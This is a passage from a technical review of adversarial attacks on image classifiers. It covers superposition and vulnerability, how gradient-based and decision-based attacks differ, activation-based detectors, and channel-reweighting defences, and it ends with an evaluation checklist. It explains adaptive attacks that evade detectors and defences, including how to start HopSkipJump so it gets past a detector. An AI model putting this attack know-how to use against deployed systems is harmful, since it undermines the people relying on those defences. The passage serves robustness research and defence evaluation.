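Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a bottleneck before the final layer. They used the gradients at the clean image to estimate how much each attack's perturbation changed each class's logit. They then compared these estimates with the theory's overlaps, *w*_c · (*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ), leaving out the true and target classes because the attack's goal fixes their signs. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit, as predicted from the class directions.

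The CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, were:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The low accuracy of the narrowest transformer doesn't explain the high correlation. A ResNet-50 stayed above 94% accuracy at every width, but its correlation rose from 0.33 with ten dimensions to 0.80 with two. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect in transformers without a bottleneck. As it reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

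Geometry alone could produce part of this trend. A random movement towards the target's side of the boundary has an average cosine of 0.64 with the boundary's perpendicular in two dimensions, but 0.26 in ten. Any successful attack therefore tends to align more closely with the predicted direction when the bottleneck is narrow.

The last column further limits how much the theory can explain. Overlap between classes fell to a fifth of its highest value, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. These networks evidently have other weaknesses, which may include interference in earlier layers that the test did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

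### Evidence for and against a larger role

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the robust network had about half the interference of the other.

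Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s of varying robustness trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, but the evidence is indirect, since adversarial training could also make activations easier to reconstruct in some other way.

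The same dictionaries allow a comparison between attacks. Gorton and Lewis counted the active directions on 100,000 images per condition:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Third block | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Fourth block | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD activated 2.8 times as many directions as clean images did in the last block, while the sign method had almost no effect there. Both attacks use gradients, so the attacker's access can't explain the difference. The counts don't show that all 351 directions contributed to the error, and a dictionary may also need more directions to reconstruct unfamiliar activity.

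Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They measured each direction's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and calculated the number of effective features as

*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

Like the participation ratio, *F* equals *n* when *n* units have equal shares, but it gives small shares more weight. In the earlier example, where three units have shares of 15%, 12% and 10% and thirteen have about 4.85% each, *F* is 14.5 and the participation ratio is 12.9. Bereska and colleagues divide *F* by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

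Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase superposition as well as reduce it. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to a factor of two, while on ten-class tasks it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many.

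These results count against using the amount of superposition to estimate a network's vulnerability. The pair of three-class networks shows that the arrangement of the feature directions matters too. The results don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose ImageNet networks faced a much harder task with 1,000 classes.

### What the theory implies for decision-based attacks

The formula for the best perturbation contains only the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds it. As an initial check, Stevinson and colleagues tried two attacks that use scores instead of gradients. On the 90-class network, cosine similarity with the prediction was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates gradients from score differences, and 0.55 for Square Attack, compared with 0.97 for the gradient-based attack PGD. They did not test an attack that uses only labels.

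When an ℓ2 decision-based attack like HopSkipJump converges, its perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary. In the linear bottleneck network, this direction is *E*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ). HopSkipJump should therefore converge to the same direction as ℓ2 PGD aimed at the same class, and act on the same features in the same proportions.

An unfinished HopSkipJump run would match less well. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation that reaches it but is twice as long as the shortest one would have a cosine of only 0.5 with the shortest. Tracking the cosine as HopSkipJump makes more queries on the synthetic network would test the prediction with little compute. The prediction is weaker for real classifiers, because their boundaries are curved and the two attacks may settle at different points or in different classes.

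### Which unit to use

Channels are a suitable unit for early convolutional layers. The weights directly define Coppola and Lee's sixteen channels, and an experimenter can swap every possible set of them without training a second model. The main error is that a channel analysis splits any feature that spans several channels, which makes the feature's effect look more widespread than it is.

In the last layer, the classifier's weights give the class directions exactly. These directions overlap, so movement along one also changes the readouts of others, and adding up the readouts counts the same movement more than once. The weight difference recommended earlier for channels avoids this double counting.

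Middle layers and transformer residual streams usually require learned directions, which introduce errors. Stevinson and colleagues passed the activity of a large vision transformer through sparse autoencoders, one layer at a time, using images that the model had labelled correctly. At the second, fifth and eighth layers, the model still labelled 99% of the clean images correctly, and the autoencoder undid only 1% to 2% of successful attacks. At layer 11, the model labelled 86% of the clean images correctly and the autoencoder undid 11% of the attacks, so an effect of similar size measured at that layer could come from the autoencoder.

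The number of learned directions also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that, with a weak sparsity penalty, larger dictionaries kept splitting features into more pieces. They recommend comparing counts made with identical settings and not treating any single count as absolute. Comparisons of attacks on one network can meet this condition if they use the same dictionary for every attack.

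A swap of learned directions can avoid part of the reconstruction error. Instead of replacing the layer with the autoencoder's output, the experimenter adds the attack's change along the chosen directions to the clean activity:

*h*(Φ) = *h* + Σ over *j* in Φ of (*a*ⱼ′ − *a*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ.

The part of *h′* − *h* that the dictionary does not reproduce needs to be swapped in separately. If swapping in that part alone changes the label, the dictionary omits a component that is enough to cause the error.

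When a channel swap suggests that an attack has a widespread effect, testing feature directions on the same images is also useful. If changing the label takes twelve channels but only two learned directions, the attack acts through a few features that each span many channels. If it takes many channels and many directions, the effect is more likely to be spread across many features.

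## What the pattern means for failures, detection and defence

Where an attack stops affects how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer, how easily another small change undoes the error, and what a detector inside the network can pick up. All three matter when building a defence from channel measurements.

### Confident errors and errors near the boundary

Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, measured the confidence of two classifiers, meaning the highest probability they gave any class, under the four attacks in AutoAttack. Both were wide residual networks, with 28 and 70 layers, trained normally on CIFAR-100. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, they gave wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. Their errors were generally less confident under the other three attacks, which were FAB,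 Square Attack and a targeted version of Auto-PGD.

FAB's result is expected, because it is a minimum-distance attack. The targeted Auto-PGD has a fixed budget, though, so a fixed budget alone doesn't guarantee confident errors. The likely reason is its loss. AutoAttack normally runs this version with a form of DLR, the loss that divides the gap between logits by their spread. If the logits of a wrong class, the true class and a third class are 1, 0 and 0, the DLR is 1 and the confidence in the wrong class is 58%. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the same DLR but a confidence above 99.9%, so maximising DLR doesn't favour the more confident error.

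A low-confidence error also isn't necessarily near the decision boundary, especially with a hundred classes. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the predicted class has a probability of 20% and the true class 0.1%, the margin is −ln(200), or about −5.3. Confidence is low because most of the probability is spread over other wrong classes, but the true class is still far behind the predicted one. Studies of near-boundary errors should therefore report the margin as well as the confidence.

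Rezaei didn't test how easily the errors reverse, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming the boundary is flat. Adding independent noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value changes the image's distance from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation. If an adversarial example lies a distance *d* past the boundary, the noise restores the correct label with probability Φ(−*d*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is about 50% when *d* is much smaller than *σ*, 16% when they are equal and 0.1% when *d* is three times *σ*.

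Saving an image in the usual 8-bit format adds rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. For a CIFAR-10 image with a perturbation of length 0.13, HopSkipJump's binary search stops within about a millionth of the boundary. Saving such examples in 8-bit format could therefore restore the correct label for around half of them. An Auto-PGD example with six times the perturbation it needs would lie hundreds of standard deviations past the boundary, so rounding would almost never restore its correct label.

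This fragility gives a defender little protection. The errors are easy to reverse because the attack stopped near the boundary, and an attacker who expects noise can go a little further past it. Lengthening the HopSkipJump perturbation by 0.0034, less than 3%, would keep 99.9% of the errors after rounding.

### What detectors see inside the network

A detector tries to recognise attacked images so that the system can reject them. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that confident errors tend to come with more abnormal internal activations, which makes them easier to catch for detectors that use those activations. DeepFool's examples are sometimes hard to detect, but the classifier has little confidence in their wrong labels, so the paper proposes using confidence as a second test.

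Detection can vary greatly between attacks, as Rezaei's results show. Rezaei's detector uses a layer's singular directions, which are patterns of input activity ranked by how strongly the layer's weights amplify them. It adds up the squared activity along the 100 weakest directions it retains and rejects the image if this sum, called tail energy, exceeds a threshold. Each direction can span many channels, so the detector measures activity along something like feature directions and doesn't count channels.

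The table gives the results for layer 18 of the normally trained 70-layer network. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image has a higher tail energy than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The last column gives each attack's success rate when the threshold rejects about 2% of clean images.

| Attack | Aim | AUC | Success despite the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Fixed budget | 91.1% | 75.4% |
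| Auto-PGD, targeted | Fixed budget | 99.0% | 14.0% |
| FAB, targeted | Minimum distance | 56.4% | 97.7% |
| Square Attack | Fixed budget, scores only | 52.8% | 97.8% |

The detector missed three-quarters of the cross-entropy attacks despite an AUC of 91.1%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject far too many clean images. A detection study needs to report the detection rate at a low, stated false-alarm rate.

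The targeted Auto-PGD left less confident errors than the cross-entropy version but was easier to detect, which runs against *SafetyNet*'s trade-off. Output confidence and internal disturbance evidently don't always rise together. Having a budget doesn't make an attack detectable either, because Square Attack has one and its detection score was close to chance. Square Attack normally stops once the label changes, so its low score may come from a small overshoot or from its lack of gradients. HopSkipJump has a similar aim to FAB and, like Square Attack, uses no gradients, so this detector would probably miss it too, but Rezaei didn't test any decision-based attacks.

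The best layer also depends on the attack. In the network's final layer, tail energy perfectly separated images attacked with cross-entropy Auto-PGD from clean ones, but the AUC was 48.4% for the targeted version, 34.0% for FAB and 34.6% for Square Attack. An AUC well below 50%, as with FAB and Square Attack, means that attacked images usually had less tail energy than clean ones. A detector could use this by flagging unusually low values as well as high ones.

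Rezaei then used the detector to send suspicious images to an adversarially trained network instead of rejecting them. The threshold was set so that the combined system matched that network's clean accuracy of 75.2%. Targeted Auto-PGD succeeded against the combined system 15.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% against the adversarially trained network alone. But Square Attack succeeded 88.4% of the time against the combined system, compared with 51.1% against the network alone. Because an attacker can choose the attack, the combined system was weaker in the worst case.

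Even the improvement against Auto-PGD is doubtful. The combined system sends most of those images to the same robust network that fails on 57.3% of direct attacks, so an attack success rate of 15.2% is hard to explain unless the attacker made the examples against the normal network only. An attacker who targeted the whole system could do better, and Rezaei leaves that test to future work. On the adversarially trained 28-layer network, tail energy no longer consistently separated clean images from attacked ones.

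Other detectors have different weaknesses. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) reports detection rates above 96.91% on handwritten digits for every attack tested except PGD, which it detected at a rate of 83.88%. That detector relies partly on the classifier's uncertainty, and it performs worse when large perturbations make an image's features resemble those of ordinary training images. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) likewise finds that confidence separates clean images from attacks with small perturbations, and uses traces in the pixels to detect larger perturbations.

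Combining two tests helps only if an attacker can't find an attack between the two that evades both. This is easy to check by varying the confidence parameter *κ* in the Carlini-Wagner attack. *ML-LOO* (2019) cites earlier work in which a well-known detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's features spread among their neighbours, failed when *κ* varied. *ML-LOO*'s own tests use *κ* = 0, *κ* = 50 and a mixture of values from 1 to 29. According to *AEGIS* (2026), detectors based on feature statistics also often get worse on deeper networks and complex data.

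### Why a good detection rate may not last

An attacker can optimise against a detector's score as well as the classifier's output. Against Rezaei's detector, an attacker with access to gradients could add a tail-energy penalty to the loss and search for an image that is both misclassified and below the detector's threshold. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, using Carlini-Wagner as its basic attack.

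*Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) argues that its detector and the classifier would be hard to attack together because the detector's random simulation and distance estimates make gradients difficult to obtain. That would hinder gradient-based attacks but wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only the system's decisions. The paper reports good results against the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidences of 10 and 20, but acknowledges that attacks other than PGD may leave different traces in the hidden layers.

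*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) adds a theoretical reason for doubt by showing that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though one far too slow to use. Suppose a system accepts clean images and never accepts a wrongly labelled image within a distance *ε* of the original. Given an image that an attacker has moved by up to *ε*/2, the new classifier searches everything within *ε*/2 of it for a point that the system accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds, because the original is one such point. Any accepted point lies within *ε* of the original, so its label must be correct.

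A claim of robust detection at *ε* therefore implies that robust classification is possible at *ε*/2. One CIFAR-10 detector that the paper examines was reported to have 75% robust accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2.9, about 22 times the median length HopSkipJump needed on an ordinary network. The paper finds that most such claims imply much better robustness than the best classifiers of the time had achieved. It concludes that the researchers making these claims had shown that their detectors caught some fixed attacks and then inferred robustness to all attacks.

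### Defences that reweight channels

Bai et al. and Yan et al. each designed a defence to reduce the unusual channel activity they had observed. Both defences add a small classifier to one or more layers, use it to estimate how important each channel is, and rescale the channels before passing them on. Both also train the whole network on adversarial examples.

The first defence, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), averages each channel over its positions and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. Let *M*ⱼₖ be the weight that links channel *j* to class *k* in this classifier. During training, CAS multiplies channel *j* by *M*ⱼᵧ, its weight for the true class *y*. At test time the true class is unknown, so CAS uses the weight for the class that the small classifier predicts. Bai and colleagues train the network with the loss

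*L* = CE(*p*, *y*) + (*β*/*S*) Σₛ CE(*p*ₛ, *y*),

where CE is cross-entropy, *p* is the network's final prediction, *p*ₛ is the prediction of the small classifier in module *s*, *S* is the number of modules and *β* sets their influence. They got the best results from a single module in the network's last block.

The second defence, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), calculates importance separately for each image. A small probe network first predicts the class from the layer's channels. CIFS then takes the probe's two highest logits and measures how fast their sum would change if every value in channel *j* rose by the same amount. This derivative, *g*ⱼ, is the channel's relevance. In the main version, CIFS multiplies the channel by

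*r*ⱼ = e^(*g*ⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(*g*ᵢ),

which is close to zero for channels of low or negative relevance. The training loss has the same two parts as that of CAS, with slightly different weights.

Using the two highest logits works better than using one because they often include the true class even when the probe is wrong. Under 20-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.6% of images and in the top two for 71.7%. Yan and colleagues found that the probe was right on 48.7% of the images attacked through it, while the full network was right on 55.0% of the same images, so the later layers can correct some of the probe's mistakes.

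Both groups tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. These are the percentages of images classified correctly at the end of training, and "plain" means adversarial training without either defence:

| Test | Bai and colleagues: plain | Bai and colleagues: CAS | Yan and colleagues: plain | Yan and colleagues: CAS | Yan and colleagues: CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.3 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 83.9 |
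| PGD, 20 steps | 46.5 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| PGD with the CW loss | 49.0 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 50.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | – | 44.7 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| NAttack (scores only) | 45.1 | 83.3 | – | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 41.9 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 46.2 |

The two groups disagree about whether CAS helps. Bai and colleagues attacked the network through the same combined loss used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker change the balance between the final prediction and the small classifiers, and reported results for the most damaging balance. When 100-step PGD targeted only the final prediction, CAS appeared to keep 88.2% accuracy, higher than its accuracy on clean images. When the attack concentrated on the first CAS module, accuracy fell to 43.2%, below the 44.7% of plain adversarial training.

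An attack that works properly should not leave a classifier more accurate than it was on clean images. The module's design probably explains the failure. At test time, CAS selects its weights according to the predicted class, and gradients can't pass through the choice of a class. An attack on the final prediction therefore gets no direct signal about how to make the module select the wrong weights, but an attack on the module itself does.

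The NAttack result is misleading for a similar reason. NAttack is a black-box attack that estimates perturbations from the model's scores, and Bai and colleagues allowed it up to 20,000 queries on each of 1,000 images. It left CAS with 83.3% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.7% within the same limit, so adversarial examples existed for many images on which NAttack found none. The apparent gain of 38 percentage points against NAttack mostly reflects NAttack's failure to find them. Under AutoAttack, Bai and colleagues measured a gain of 2.8 points at the end of training and 0.8 points at the best checkpoint.

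CIFS held up better. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD stayed between 48.7% and 52.8% however the attacker balanced the losses, and it kept a gain of 2.2 points under a reduced AutoAttack made up of Auto-PGD and Square Attack on 2,000 images. But much of the gain comes from avoiding the late overfitting that affects adversarial training. At the best point in training, CIFS had 49.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD and the plain network had 49.5%. On a wider network, the plain version did better, with 54.2% against 52.0% for CIFS. Combining CIFS with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%. Yan and colleagues evaluated their own defence, so an independent adaptive attack would be a stronger test.

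Concentration is not by itself a sign of weakness. In the main version of CIFS, the network came to rely on a few highly relevant channels near the output, and most others were usually inactive. Swapping channels in such a layer might well show a concentrated effect, yet the network was more robust than the plain one at the end of training.

The gains of two or three points from reweighting channels address only a small part of the problem. Rezaei also tested a more recent adversarially trained network, which used additional generated images in training and was the top wide residual network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking when Rezaei selected it. Targeted Auto-PGD still had a success rate of 57.3% against it.

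### The failure of k-Winner-Takes-All

k-Winner-Takes-All keeps only the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. This might seem a natural way to stop attacks from activating channels that clean images leave inactive. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that kept the largest 20% of values in each activation layer. It classified 76.5% of clean images correctly and 50.7% under 20-step PGD, a better result than CAS achieved in the same test. A 100-step attack that averages gradients then reduced its accuracy to 16.7%.

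The defence had made the gradients unreliable. Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of two values, 1.00 and 0.99. Raising the second by 0.02 changes which one the layer keeps, so the output jumps, but the gradient at the original point doesn't reflect that jump. PGD follows this gradient and steps in unhelpful directions. Averaging gradients over many nearby points smooths out the jumps and recovers a useful direction.

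Bai and colleagues found a similar collapse in Stochastic Activation Pruning, which keeps activations at random with a probability that depends on their size. Its accuracy fell from 46.4% under PGD to 20.0% under an attack that averages over the random choices. CAS doesn't share this weakness, scoring 53.2% and 56.5% under the two averaging attacks. But it failed when Yan and colleagues attacked its module directly, which shows that an adaptive attack has to target the step that makes the gradient misleading, and that averaging doesn't do this for every defence.

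### Protecting only the most vulnerable channels

Coppola and Lee suggest that their results could lead to more efficient defences aimed at individual channels, but they neither propose nor test one. The idea is attractive for their CIFAR-10 network because three channels were enough to break it under Auto-PGD.

The simplest version would shrink the large kernels of the vulnerable channels, but batch normalisation would cancel the change in networks that use it. Fixing the channels at their average values would stop the attack from acting through them, but it would also remove whatever they contribute on clean images. When Ghorbani and Zou did something similar to 16 filters, clean accuracy fell by seven points.

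A small calculation shows how misleading a test on old examples could be. Take the additive example from the comparison of attacks, with a clean margin of 1 and three channels that carry 45% of the effect between them. Suppose a defence blocks those three channels completely and costs no clean accuracy:

| | Fixed budget | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin without the defence | 4.0 | 1.1 |
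| Fall in margin with three channels blocked | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Final margin | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Label | Wrong | Correct |

The defence stops every saved minimum-distance example of this kind but none of the fixed-budget ones. A minimum-distance attacker can still get past it by making the perturbation longer. The other thirteen channels carry 55% of the effect, so a perturbation in the same direction has to be 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as long as the one that first reached the boundary. For a typical HopSkipJump perturbation on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 norm would rise from 0.13 to about 0.24, which is still very small. A new search might find a better direction that needs a smaller increase.

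The effect could also move to other channels, since Coppola and Lee's swaps of seven channels suggest that the attack could already cause an error in more than one way. Protecting three channels in one layer is therefore unlikely to be enough, though it might usefully supplement adversarial training.

A convincing test would have to meet these conditions:

- **New attacks.** The experimenter attacks the protected network from scratch, with the protection included in the gradients, and runs HopSkipJump again on the protected network's labels.
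- **New channel swaps.** The experimenter repeats the swaps on the new examples. If other channels now carry the effect and the perturbations are hardly larger, the protection has only moved the problem.
- **Comparison channels.** Protecting three random channels, and the three lowest-ranked ones, shows whether choosing the vulnerable channels mattered.
- **Clean accuracy.** The protected network should lose little clean accuracy, and less than adversarial training would lose for the same gain in robustness.

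The experimenter should choose the channels using one set of images, test the defence on another, and repeat the procedure on several separately trained networks. The median size of the smallest successful perturbation is a better main result than the success rate at one perturbation budget, because it shows how much larger a perturbation the attacker needs once the defence is in place.

### What an evaluator should run

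An evaluator needs both families of attack because they fail for different reasons. For a network with a channel defence or a detector, the minimum would be:

| | Gradient-based attacks | Decision-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks to run | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR; Carlini-Wagner at several values of *κ* | HopSkipJump at several query budgets |
| How to adapt them | Include every added classifier and detector in the loss, with different weights; average gradients if the output jumps or varies | Query the complete system, and count a wrong label as a success only if the detector accepts the image |
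| Signs of a failed attack | Accuracy rises above its clean value, or a label-only attack finds smaller perturbations | Perturbations are still shrinking when the queries run out |
| Results to report | Budget, loss, final margin and confidence | Number of queries, median perturbation size and share of errors that survive 8-bit rounding |

When the system has a detector, the decision-based attack HopSkipJump needs a different starting image, because the detector may reject the usual noisy one. The evaluator can start from a clean image of another class that the detector accepts, then move towards the original while keeping both the wrong label and the detector's acceptance. This requires no knowledge of how the detector works.

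An evaluator should report each attack's success rate separately, along with the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds. An average over attacks would have hidden Square Attack's 88.4% success rate against Rezaei's combined system. Results for a detector should also include the rate of false alarms on clean images and the accuracy on the clean images it accepts. A study that makes a claim about channels should repeat the channel measurements on the adaptive examples, because a real attacker would use those against the defended network.
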